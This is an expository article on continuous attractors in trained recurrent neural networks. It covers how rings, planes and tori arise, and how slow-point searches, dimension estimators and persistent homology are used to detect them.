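# Ring, plane and higher-dimensional continuous attractors in trained recurrent networks

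## What a continuous attractor is and what shapes it can take

A continuous attractor is a connected set of resting states in a dynamical system, such as a line or a circle. A system that starts near the set moves onto it and stays at the point it reaches. Theoretical neuroscientists have used the idea since the 1970s to explain how a brain could store a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the direction an animal is facing. Researchers have since found similar sets in artificial neural networks trained to remember such quantities.

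The simplest continuous attractor is a line, which can hold one number between two extremes. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) describes a line attractor in networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Other quantities correspond to other shapes, such as a ring for a heading, which returns to its starting value after a full turn, or a plane for a position on a floor, which needs two coordinates. Whether training produces an attractor with the corresponding shape is an empirical question.

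### A recurrent network as a dynamical system

A recurrent neural network is a collection of simple units whose activities feed back into one another. The activities of all n units at one moment make up the state x, a point in n-dimensional space. If u stands for the input, the network is a rule for how the state changes:

dx/dt = F(x, u)

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, used a typical version. Leaving out the noise they added, it is

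τ dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + W_in u + b)

The term −x makes each unit's activity decay with time constant τ. The matrix W holds the strengths of the connections between units, W_in feeds the input to the units, b is a constant, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit's total input. Another matrix maps the state to the output. The networks typically had 256 units, so W alone contains 65,536 adjustable numbers.

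Training sets the network's weights. The network runs through many examples of a task, and a loss function measures the squared difference between its output and the desired output. Backpropagation through time then computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and the cycle repeats. This loss has no term for the network's resting states or their shape.

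A fixed point is a state x* with F(x*, u) = 0, so a network placed there stays there while the input u is constant. It is stable if states that start close enough to it remain close. The behavior of nearby states can be estimated from the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives ∂F_i/∂x_j at x*. A small displacement δ obeys dδ/dt = Jδ to a first approximation, so a displacement along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ changes as e^(λt). It shrinks if the real part of λ is negative and grows if the real part is positive. If λ is zero, the displacement neither shrinks nor grows to first order. In networks that update in discrete steps, x_(t+1) = G(x_t, u_t), a fixed point satisfies G(x*, u) = x*, and the eigenvalue that leaves a displacement unchanged to first order is 1 instead of 0.

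*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) defines a continuous attractor as a surface in state space made up of fixed points that are stable in directions off the surface and marginally stable along it, meaning that a nudge along the surface neither decays nor grows. For a surface of dimension l in a d-dimensional state space, the theory requires that, at every point, l eigenvalues have zero real part and the other d − l have real parts safely below zero.

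Other papers use looser definitions. *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) accepts any set of stable fixed points, which would include two isolated resting states. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy, 2023) requires a connected surface of fixed points, but its only condition on the eigenvalues is that their largest real part be zero. This allows an extra zero eigenvalue in a direction off the surface, and a zero eigenvalue alone doesn't determine stability. For example, the one-variable systems dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ both have eigenvalue 0 at the origin, but nearby states slowly return to the origin in the first and move away from it in the second.

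This also limits what linearisation can establish. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem in support of the method. The theorem covers hyperbolic fixed points, which have no eigenvalue on the boundary between growth and decay. Near such a point, the linear approximation has the same qualitative behaviour as the full network. Points on a continuous attractor are never hyperbolic, so the theorem does not cover them, and one has to check that the neighbouring states are at rest as well as compute the eigenvalues.

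Almost any small change to the weights destroys an exact continuous attractor. Researchers therefore usually find approximate continuous attractors in trained networks. These are attracting surfaces along which the state drifts so slowly that they work as continuous attractors for the length of the task.

### Why a continuous value calls for a continuum

A network can store discrete memories using only isolated fixed points. Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy trained several kinds of network on a task with three input channels, each of which emits pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. The network has to keep outputting the latest pulse value from every channel. There are eight possible combinations of values, and the networks that learned the task formed eight stable fixed points, one for each combination.

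If a pulse can take any value between −1 and 1 but the network still has a finite number of stable points, each stored value drifts towards one of them and the memory becomes a rounded version of the original. To hold every value without rounding, the network needs a different resting state for each. These states should join up, because a slightly different pulse pushes the network to a slightly different state. One continuous value therefore gives a curve of fixed points, and two independent values give a surface. More generally, *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) states, in its account of the standard picture, that a d-dimensional continuous attractor supports a d-dimensional persistent memory.

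The argument is strongly suggestive but not a proof, because a network's activity could keep changing in directions that don't affect its output, or the network could store an angle as the phase of an oscillation and never come to rest. Resting states are still the most direct solution, and a fixed readout can recover the stored value from them at any moment.

The surface has to attract because a system in which every state is at rest would store all the noise. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) quantifies the benefit. If N units carry independent noise and the surface has K dimensions, the dynamics erase the noise in the other N − K directions. The noise that remains along the surface is about √(K/N) times the size of the original noise, or about 4.5 per cent for 1,000 units and a two-dimensional surface. Even in a perfect continuous attractor, this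 remaining noise accumulates as a random drift of the stored value, with a variance proportional to KT/N after a time T.

### A line, a ring and a plane worked out

Ságodi and colleagues give a line attractor made of two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊  and  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

where [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers by zero. Any two non-negative activities that add up to 1 are a fixed point; with (0.3, 0.7), for example, both right-hand sides vanish. The eigenvalues are 0 along this segment and −2 across it. Started at (0.5, 0.9), the network keeps the difference between its units and loses the excess in their sum, which brings it to (0.3, 0.7).

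For a ring, take a state in the plane and describe it by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ:

dr/dt = r(1 − r²)  and  dθ/dt = 0

Every state with r = 1 is at rest. If r = 1 + ε with ε small, then dε/dt = (1 + ε)(−2ε − ε²), which is −2ε to first order. The eigenvalue across the ring is therefore −2, so the circle attracts nearby states. The eigenvalue along the ring is 0, because the angle does not change. A state that starts at r = 0.5 and θ = 40° moves straight outwards and is within half a per cent of the circle after three units of time, still at 40°. The origin is also a fixed point, but a repelling one, with both eigenvalues equal to 1. If dθ/dt were a non-zero constant, the circle would be just as attractive, but it would be a limit cycle, with the state travelling round it forever. Finding activity on a circle therefore does not by itself establish a ring attractor.

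A linear network can have a plane attractor. With τ = 1 and no input, its dynamics are dx/dt = −x + Wx, and the Jacobian is W minus the identity matrix. If W has exactly two eigenvalues equal to 1 and all the others have real parts below 1, feedback cancels decay in two directions but not in the rest, and the fixed points form a plane. In a three-unit example, each unit excites itself with weight 2/3 and inhibits the other two with weight 1/3. Each activity then changes at a rate equal to minus the average of all three, so the average decays to zero while the differences between the units stay the same. From (3, 1, −1), the network settles at (2, 0, −2). Any three activities that sum to zero are a resting state, and the surface is two-dimensional because two of them can be chosen freely.

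The cancellation has to be accurate. If the two eigenvalues were 0.99, the memory would fade with a time constant 100 times that of a single unit, which is long enough for some tasks but not others.

### Storing and adding with the same surface

An input can push the state along the surface, and the state stays where it is when the input stops. In the three-unit network, suppose an input drives the first unit up and the second down at rate 1 for one unit of time. The state moves from (2, 0, −2) to (3, −1, −2) and remains there. A second pulse would add to the first, so the network integrates its input over time, using the same mechanism that stores the state. An input that drives all three units equally has no lasting effect, because it pushes the state off the plane and the displacement decays.

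Rings are harder because the direction along the surface differs from place to place. In the ring example, an input that adds a constant push to the right moves the state clockwise on the upper half of the circle and anticlockwise on the lower half, so the state ends up at the rightmost point wherever it started. Such an input can set the stored angle to a particular value but cannot add a turn to it. To add a turn, the input's effect must depend on the present state, so that a turning speed ω gives dθ/dt = ω everywhere on the ring.

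Khona and Fiete describe the standard way to build by hand a ring network that performs path integration, which means adding up one's own movements to keep track of heading or position. The designer makes extra copies of the ring network and offsets their connections slightly, some clockwise and some anticlockwise. At rest, the copies push the activity pattern equally in opposite directions, so it stays still. A turning signal strengthens one set of copies, and the pattern moves around the ring until the signal stops.

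### Which shape for which variable

These examples suggest that the surface in a trained network may have the same topology as the set of values it represents. It must if different values get different states and close values get close states, because the surface is then a continuous one-to-one copy of that set.

| What the network has to hold | Expected surface | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One number between two limits | Line segment | 1 |
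| One angle | Ring | 1 |
| Two independent numbers | Flat sheet | 2 |
| Two independent angles | Torus (the surface of a doughnut) | 2 |

An angle is better stored on a ring than on a line. A line would put 359° and 1° at opposite ends, so a small turn through north would require a jump across the whole memory. Two angles together form a torus, because for each value of the first angle the second traces out a full circle, and these circles make up a doughnut-shaped surface. A sheet and a torus are both two-dimensional, so telling them apart requires looking for loops as well as counting dimensions.

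A continuous attractor may not have the shape that the task's variables suggest. A loss function penalises errors only on the examples it covers, so it doesn't constrain what the network does elsewhere. When Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy trained a network on pairs of numbers drawn from a flat region with a hole in the middle, the network formed a disk with no hole. A network might also store information that the task doesn't require, or store less than the experimenter supposes. The attractor's shape would then depend on what the network stores rather than on the experimenter's list of variables.

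### Where the idea came from

Modellers proposed ring and torus attractors in animal brains long before anyone looked for them in trained networks. In mammals, each head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction. Modellers explained these cells with units arranged in a circle by preferred direction, where nearby units excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so that a single bump of activity can rest at any angle. The usual theory needed very many neurons for the bump to rest anywhere, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) proved that a ring of only six is enough if its excitation has exactly the right strength. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced places across a room. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (Burak and Fiete,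 2009) modelled them with a sheet of 128 by 128 neurons whose opposite edges connect, which makes the wiring a torus. Over about 260 metres of a rat's recorded path, the model's position estimate accumulated less than 15 centimetres of error. Position in a room has two coordinates, and a repeating grid records each only up to the grid's period, so together they form a torus rather than a flat sheet.

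Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, later imaged a bump of activity that followed a fruit fly's heading, then used a laser to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared, and the artificial one persisted after the laser was turned off, staying in place for several seconds or drifting gradually to neighbouring positions. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded groups of grid cells in rats and found the signature of a torus in all six groups during foraging, in five during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The sleep results are the most informative because a sleeping rat gets no information about position from its surroundings. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal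 topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key part in making the torus appear in such data.

Khona and Fiete point out that in animal experiments, activity may look low-dimensional simply because the animal's behaviour or sensory input is. Trained networks can remove this ambiguity, because a researcher can hold the input constant, start the state anywhere, watch where it goes and compute the Jacobian from the weights. Nobody builds a ring or a torus into the wiring, so if one appears, training produced it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task end up with widely different weights but the same topology of fixed points, which gives some reason to expect regularity in the structures that training produces.

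## How dimension and topology are measured

To find out whether a trained network's weights produce a ring, a plane or a torus, an analyst looks for states where the network's activity nearly stops changing, counts the directions in which it nearly stops, estimates the dimension of the whole set of states and searches the set for loops. The analyst then removes the input to see whether the shape persists.

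### Searching for slow points

Running a network forwards leads to its stable fixed points, and running its equations backwards leads to points that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), got round this by treating the search as a minimisation problem. They defined

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

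which is half the squared speed of the network in state x. It is zero at a fixed point of any kind and positive everywhere else. The analyst runs the network on its task, picks a few hundred of the states it visits, and then holds the input constant while an optimiser moves each state downhill on q. During this descent the state no longer follows the network's own dynamics, so it can settle on a saddle. In a 1,000-unit network that had learned a three-channel pulse task like the one in the previous section, Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were the memories and the other 18 were unstable.

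The function q can also have local minima where the network is slow but not still. Its gradient is JᵀF, which vanishes either where F = 0 or where the Jacobian J has a zero eigenvalue. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable example:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁² − ¼ − a  and  dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

For a > 0 this system has no fixed points, but q has a minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where the eigenvalues are 0 and −2. Trajectories converge on this region and move through it slowly. Since there are no fixed points, the zero eigenvalue can't come from a line of them. A single slow point with a zero eigenvalue is therefore weak evidence of a continuous attractor, and the analyst needs many slow points that together cover a surface.

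Whether they seem to cover one depends on the cut-off for q. Take the ring from the previous section, with dr/dt = r(1 − r²), and add a slight drift, dθ/dt = 0.001 sin 4θ. The ring now has eight fixed points, alternately stable and unstable, and the state never drifts faster than 0.06° per unit of time. For a task that lasts 20 units this is a good approximate ring attractor. The accepted states look very different at different cut-offs:

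| Cut-off for q | Accepted states |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | A band from r = 0.92 to r = 1.06, plus a disc around the repelling point at the origin |
| 10⁻⁶ | The whole ring, as a thin line |
| 10⁻⁸ | Eight short arcs that cover 9 per cent of the ring |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Eight dots that cover less than 1 per cent |

If the optimiser runs until it converges, the states move along the ring to the eight fixed points, which has the same effect as a very strict cut-off. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore looked for all slow points, whether or not they were local minima of q, starting from 10,000 states (*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, 2020).

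Sussillo and Barak tried cut-offs from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴. To replace a network with a patchwork of linear systems, they chose points just below 10⁻¹⁰. This was a compromise, because accurate linear approximations need a strict cut-off, while covering the whole surface needs a loose one. On their definition, 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a speed of about 0.000014 per unit of time, and 10⁻⁴ to 0.014, which would shift the state by about 0.4 over 30 units of time.

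Published cut-offs for q are hard to compare because papers define q differently. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) uses 10⁻⁸, while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁰ but leaves out the factor ½. *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) divides by the number of units instead of by 2, which makes q 128 times smaller at the same speed for a network of 256 units. Step size also matters if a program simulates a continuous-time network in discrete steps and measures movement per step, because halving the step divides q by four.

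One alternative is to rank the points by speed. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) starts from about 1,000 states in each memory period and keeps the 100 slowest. This gives every network the same number of points, but it selects 100 points even from a network that has no slow states.

A search can also miss fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes an exact method for finding the fixed points of low-rank networks with piecewise-linear units. One such network had 17 fixed points, and an approximate search with the same computing budget generally didn't find them all. That search didn't work by minimising q, but minimising q can also miss points, so a gap in a cloud of slow points may only mean that the search was incomplete. The exact method requires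 too much computation for networks of even moderate rank.

### Counting slow directions

At each slow point, the analyst computes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. In continuous time, a displacement along an eigenvector lasts for about 1/|Re λ|. In discrete time each step multiplies it by λ, so its time constant is

τ = 1/|ln |λ||

steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5, 0.99 gives 99.5 and 0.999 gives about 1,000. The formula uses only the size of λ, so it treats 0.99 and −0.99 alike, although with −0.99 the displacement changes sign at every step. A memory that stays still needs eigenvalues near 1, and not just anywhere near the unit circle, which contains all complex numbers of size 1.

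How near is near enough depends on the task. Aitken and colleagues, whose networks read texts, compare the time constants with the average document length and look for a gap between the slow directions and the rest. For a task of 100 steps, time constants of 400, 350, 6 and 5 would clearly indicate two slow directions, but with 400, 150, 60 and 25, any count would be arbitrary. Aitken and colleagues also calculate how much of each eigenvector lies within the surface of slow points, because a slow direction that points out of the surface doesn't help move the state along it.

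The same analysis shows which parts of an input the network keeps. Near a fixed point, an input x_t at time t changes the state at a later time T by approximately

Σ_a r_a λ_a^(T−t) (ℓ_a · J_inp x_t)

where J_inp is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, and r_a and ℓ_a are the right and left eigenvectors that belong to λ_a. The term in brackets is the amount of the input that enters direction a. That amount then shrinks by a factor λ_a per step, and it appears in the state as a displacement along r_a. If the term in brackets is zero for every input the network receives, then direction a stores nothing, however slow it is.

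Counting eigenvalues gives the dimension of a surface near one point but doesn't determine its overall shape, because a flat sheet, a sphere and a torus all have two slow directions at every point.

### Estimating dimension from a cloud of points

In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish a surface's intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to locate a point on it, from its embedding dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A ring always has intrinsic dimension 1, but its embedding dimension is 2 if it lies in a plane and 3 or more if it bends out of the plane.

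Most estimates of the embedding dimension use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most and gives the variance μᵢ along each. The simplest estimate is the number of directions needed to reach a fixed share of the total variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic call 80 per cent a common choice, and Aitken and colleagues used 90 and 95 per cent. A fixed share can give too low a count when many directions are equally important. If 25 directions each carry 4 per cent of the variance, a 95 per cent threshold counts only 24. For networks that sort texts into N classes, where theory predicts N − 1 equal directions, Aitken and colleagues therefore also tried a share of N/(N + 1), which is always slightly more than N − 2 of those directions can reach.

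The participation ratio avoids a cut-off:

PR = (Σμᵢ)² / Σμᵢ²

If D variances are equal and the rest are zero, PR = D. Adding a very small variance changes it only slightly.

For points spread evenly around a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), both variances are ½, so PR = 1²/(¼ + ¼) = 2, although the intrinsic dimension is 1. A flat torus in four dimensions, (cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ), has four variances of ½, so PR = 2²/(4 × ¼) = 4, although the intrinsic dimension is 2. If the second circle has half the radius of the first, PR falls to 2.9. The points (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) depend on a single angle and form a warped ring, but they also have four equal variances, so their PR is 4, the same as the first torus.

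The participation ratio (PR) can also be too low. A flat sheet ten times as long as it is wide has variances in the ratio 100 to 1, which gives PR = 1.02, so a long, narrow plane attractor can measure as nearly one-dimensional.

It has a sampling bias as well. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that for large samples from high-dimensional data

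1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true

where P is the number of sampled states and Q the number of sampled units. With 100 states, 200 units and a true value of 50, the measured value would be about 29. The bias comes from products in which the same state or unit appears twice, and their corrected estimator averages only over products with distinct ones. The problem is milder for trained networks than for brains, because the analyst can record every unit and generate as many states as needed. For surfaces with a true value of 2 or 4, a few thousand states make the bias negligible.

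Intrinsic dimension is measured in small neighbourhoods. The local participation ratio applies PCA to a random point and its k nearest neighbours, then averages the result over several such points. A neighbourhood that spans a sixth of a circle has a participation ratio of 1.04, compared with 2 for the whole circle.

A maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2005, uses the distances T₁, T₂, …, T_k from a point to its nearest neighbours:

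m = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ_(j<k) ln(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹

On a curve, the distance to the j-th neighbour grows roughly in proportion to j, so the average logarithm and m are both close to 1 for large k. On a surface, the distance grows like √j, which halves the logarithms and gives m = 2.

Grassberger and Procaccia's correlation dimension is calculated from C(r), the proportion of pairs of points closer together than r. Doubling r roughly doubles C(r) on a curve and quadruples it on a surface, so the slope of log C(r) against log r is the dimension. The slope depends on the scale. For example, a torus with a very thin tube has a slope near 2 at distances smaller than the tube's width and near 1 at larger distances.

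Aitken and colleagues compared all of these estimators on networks trained to classify artificial texts into 2 to 10 classes. The two simplest, the 95 per cent threshold and the global participation ratio, gave the results closest to theory. This is probably because the shapes being measured were flat, so their embedding and intrinsic dimensions were the same. On a ring or a torus, both measures would give the wrong intrinsic dimension even with perfect data.

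Neighbourhood methods also have weaknesses. Noise spreads points in every direction, so at distances smaller than the noise, the cloud has as many dimensions as the network has units. Chun and colleagues describe the popular two-neighbour estimator as often highly sensitive to noise. Simulations produce states in sequence, and if a state's closest neighbours are the ones just before and after it, any surface will seem one-dimensional. The analyst should therefore thin out each run first.

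### Finding loops and cavities

Betti numbers count a shape's pieces and holes: b₀ is the number of connected pieces, b₁ the number of independent loops and b₂ the number of enclosed cavities. For evenly spread points, the measures compare as follows:

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio | b₀, b₁, b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 2 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Sphere (surface only) | 2 | 3 | 1, 0, 1 |
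| Flat torus in four dimensions | 2 | 4 | 1, 2, 1 |

The torus has one loop around the tube, one loop the long way round, and the hollow inside the tube.

Strictly speaking, a finite set of points has no holes, only separate pieces, so persistent homology joins the points at every distance scale and records which holes last. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) uses a version that draws an edge between any two points at most τ apart, then fills in every triangle whose three edges are present, every tetrahedron whose six edges are present, and so on. As τ grows from zero, holes open and later fill up. A hole's birth is the value of τ at which it opens, its death is the value at which it fills up, and its persistence is the difference. Holes with high persistence probably belong to the underlying shape, while short-lived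 ones are probably accidents of sampling.

Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are separate pieces when the distance threshold τ is below 0.52. At 0.52, each point joins its two neighbours and a loop appears. At 1.73, the side of the largest triangle that fits in the circle, triangles across the middle fill in the loop, so its persistence is 1.73 − 0.52 = 1.21. With 60 points, the loop appears at 0.10 and is still filled in at 1.73, so denser sampling increases its persistence.

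The analyst still has to decide how long a hole must persist to count as real. Damrich and colleagues use the relative gap in persistence between the last hole that should be real and the next one. For the two loops of a torus, this is the difference between the second and third longest persistences, divided by the second. The software toolkit in *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026), which also includes slow-point analysis, instead compares the holes with those in shuffled data.

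### Why 1, 2, 1 does not prove a torus

A torus and a sphere with two separate loops attached to it both have one piece, two loops and one cavity. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, sampled points from both shapes, and persistent homology gave the same counts for each. They then distinguished the shapes using persistent cup-length, which accounts for how the loops fit together.

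On a torus, a cut that blocks every path the long way round is a circle on the surface, and so is a cut that blocks every path around the tube. These two circles must cross. On the sphere with attached loops, a cut through a loop is a point on that loop, so the cuts through the two loops are different points and never meet.

The algebraic counterpart of a crossing is the cup product. In the data, a cut becomes a rule α that assigns 1 to each edge that crosses it and 0 to the others. The product of two rules α and β assigns the value α(x₀x₁) × β(x₁x₂) to each triangle with corners x₀, x₁, x₂, taken in a fixed order. The cup-length is the largest number of such rules, including those for cavities, that can be multiplied with a non-trivial result. It is 2 for a torus and 1 for the sphere with loops. The persistent version records the range of scales over which the product of two rules remains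 non-trivial.

If the data come from a closed surface with two sides, a non-trivial product of two independent loops proves that the surface is a torus or several tori joined together. Betti numbers are still needed to tell these apart, because a torus has two independent loops and a doughnut with two holes has four.

In the paper's tests, the method detected a torus with a missing patch, whose cavity was so short-lived that ordinary persistent homology might have missed it. It also worked on a sphere attached to a torus, where the longest-lived cavity belonged to the sphere and the cup product identified the torus's own cavity. On 27 grid-cell recordings from Gardner and colleagues, the method confirmed a torus in 17, whereas counting long-lived holes had suggested one in 24. In two of the recordings with the hole counts expected of a torus, the cavity appeared only after the longest-lived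 loop had filled up, so that cavity and loop can't have belonged to the same torus. Some of the other failures may only reflect too few cells or sampled points, so they don't show that the torus is absent.

### Noise, gaps and projection

In two dimensions, noise harms persistent homology by scattering points into the middle of a ring, which fills the hole early. In many dimensions, noise harms it by making all distances similar. If each of d coordinates carries independent noise of standard deviation σ, two points whose true distance is δ typically end up √(δ² + 2σ²d) apart. For d = 50 and σ = 0.25, neighbouring points on a circle of radius 1 end up about 2.5 apart and opposite points about 3.2, and the circle's loop can no longer be distinguished from loops created by the noise. Damrich and colleagues found no persistent loop at this noise level once the space had more than about 30 dimensions,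 and trained networks usually have more units than that.

Their remedy is to replace straight-line distances with distances based on random walks. Each point is linked to its nearest neighbours, and two points count as close if a random walker easily gets from one to the other. This recovered the circle at noise levels where ordinary distances failed. On a torus with 1,000 points it did no better than ordinary distances, and it needed denser sampling to improve on them. The worst-case computing time for detecting cavities grows as the ninth power of the number of points, so analysts often compute on a subset of landmark points. In Ivshina and colleagues' noisiest test, their method detected the torus in none of five trials with 150 landmarks and in four of five with 250.

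Uneven sampling can hide a loop even without noise. If a quarter of the circle has no points, the loop appears only at τ = 1.41, when an edge spans the gap, and its persistence drops to 0.32. If the gap exceeds a third of the circle, triangles fill the middle before the gap closes, and no loop appears. This is a risk with slow points, which tend to bunch around the few true fixed points on an approximate attractor.

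Projecting the data onto a few principal components removes much of the noise. *Time Series Featurization via Topological Data Analysis* (2018) gives two examples in which PCA removes false holes and keeps the real feature. But keeping too few components can change the topology. A flat torus whose second circle is smaller than its first has Betti numbers 1, 2, 1 when all four components are kept. With three it is squashed into the side of a cylinder, and with two it is a ring, so in both cases the numbers become 1, 1, 0. Damrich and colleagues got poor results both with too few components and with too many, which let the noise back in. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) recommends a low-dimensional flat space that is still large enough to hold the whole curved surface. Gardner and colleagues kept six components. Since the right number is seldom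 known beforehand, a result that holds for several choices is more convincing than a result for one.

### A shape in the activity or an attractor in the dynamics

All the methods that work on a cloud of points describe where the points are, and an input can put them there. Consider a network with no recurrent connections:

dx/dt = −x + Mu

Let the input be a heading, u = (cos θ, sin θ), and let M map it to the units without distortion. For each heading the network settles at x = Mu, so its activity over many headings forms a ring with intrinsic dimension 1 and Betti numbers 1, 1, 0. If the state is pushed off the ring, it returns within a few time constants. But the network has no memory, because its Jacobian is minus the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is −1 and the state decays to zero when the input stops.

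Khona and Fiete treat low-dimensional activity and quick recovery from disturbances as necessary but not sufficient for an attractor. Their decisive criterion is that the same set of states persists when the input no longer favours any one of them.

In a trained network, the analyst can test this with a free run, which lets many starting states evolve under a neutral input. Choosing the neutral input and the length of the run takes some care. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) studies networks that steer an agent that never stands still, and uses the average of the four possible actions as the neutral input. After about 25 steps, position became harder to decode because the states were moving toward fixed points unrelated to the task. Similarly, in the drifting ring described earlier, the states lie all around the ring after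 10 units of time, but nearly all of them have gathered at its four stable points after 2,000. Both results are correct, but only the one at 10 units is relevant to a task that lasts 20. Stopping too early risks including states that are only passing through. Ságodi and colleagues, who select the slow parts of such runs, warn that their selection may include such states if the fast and slow time scales are too close.

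Another test, which Burak and Fiete proposed for grid cells, is to perturb the network's state. A continuous attractor should keep only the part of the perturbation that lies along it. The network without recurrent connections fails this test because its input undoes every perturbation, including one along the ring.

The states visited during a task can also cover only part of an attractor. If a network can hold two numbers on a plane attractor but its inputs always present equal pairs, its activity will trace only a line across the plane. Letting the network run freely from displaced states can reveal the rest. For the same reason, Aitken and colleagues add random noise to the visited states before they search for slow points.

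A shape that persists without input may not consist of resting states. A network with two independent oscillations whose periods have no common multiple moves over a torus forever. Its states have Betti numbers 1, 2, 1 and cup-length 2, and the cloud of states looks the same at any time during a run without input. To distinguish this network from one with a torus of resting states, the analyst has to follow individual states over time or check that q is small everywhere on the surface.

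## A network that remembers two numbers: an approximate plane

Sussillo and Barak trained a randomly initialised network on a task that requires remembering two continuous values, then searched it for slow points. They found an approximate plane attractor, similar to the plane attractor that someone might design for this task, with one direction for each value.

### The task

The network receives one-second pulses at random times, between 5 and 30 seconds apart, each with a random value between −1 and 1. It has to output the average of the last two pulse values. A second input is 1 during each pulse and 0 the rest of the time, so that the network can distinguish a pulse of value 0 from no pulse. The loss covers only a brief period before the next pulse, so the output can take any value at other times.

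The network needs to hold both the latest pulse, I₁, and the one before it, I₀, because their average alone isn't enough to compute the next average. Pulses of 0.8 and then 0.2 have an average of 0.5, as do the same pulses in the opposite order. But if the next pulse is 0.4, the new average should be 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. I₁ and I₀ vary independently between −1 and 1, so the expected surface is a square patch of a plane.

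When a new pulse u arrives, the network must change the stored pair from (I₀, I₁) to (I₁, u), discarding the older value I₀. For example, a pulse of 0.5 must move both (0.8, −0.4) and (0.2, −0.4) to (−0.4, 0.5), so the same pulse has to move the two states by different amounts.

A linear network with a plane attractor can add pulses together, like the three-unit integrator described earlier, but it can't replace an old value with a new one. An input to a linear network adds the same displacement whatever the current state is, so two states that differ before a pulse still differ by the same amount after it. The shift therefore depends on the network's nonlinearity, which allows an input to change how the network responds to its own state. The pulse could erase the old I₀ by turning differences in I₀ into displacements off the sheet, which decay quickly.

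Other tasks also require a network to track the order in which items arrived. In an N-back task, the network must compare each item with the one N places earlier. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) reports that networks trained on such tasks use "chronological memory subspaces" to keep the items distinct.

### The sheet and its drift

The network had 100 units. Sussillo and Barak trained all its weights and biases with Hessian-free optimisation, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The mean squared error fell to about 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a typical output error of 0.0003.

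They then searched for slow points with no input, 200 times at each cut-off for q (half the squared speed). The points with q up to 10⁻⁴, the loosest cut-off, formed a two-dimensional sheet. At every slow point, the Jacobian had two eigenvalues close to zero, and displacements in the other 98 directions decayed quickly. The network therefore had as many slow directions as the task has values to remember.

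That cut-off seems too loose for a network this accurate, because a state that kept moving at that speed would drift a long way between pulses. The search stopped as soon as q fell below the cut-off, so many of the fastest accepted points probably lie slightly off the sheet and would soon return to it. A state only 0.014 from the sheet has q = 10⁻⁴ if its displacement decays at a rate of 1 per second.

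A stricter search, with up to 10,000 optimiser steps, found two points with q around 10⁻²¹. At that speed, a state would take about 700 years to travel one unit of distance. Sussillo and Barak call them fixed points but note that they might be "ghosts", places where q has a local minimum just above zero, though the difference has no practical effect here. One point attracts states from both directions along the sheet. The other is a saddle, which attracts states along one direction and repels them along the other.

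These two points shape the drift on the sheet. To make the drift visible, Sussillo and Barak started the network from slow points with q of at most 10⁻⁷ and let it run for 1,000 seconds. The initial speed was at most 0.00045 per second, and at that speed the state would move at most about 0.013 in 30 seconds but 0.45 in 1,000 seconds. By contrast, in a normal trial of about 30 seconds, a new pulse pushed the state off the sheet, and the state quickly returned to it.

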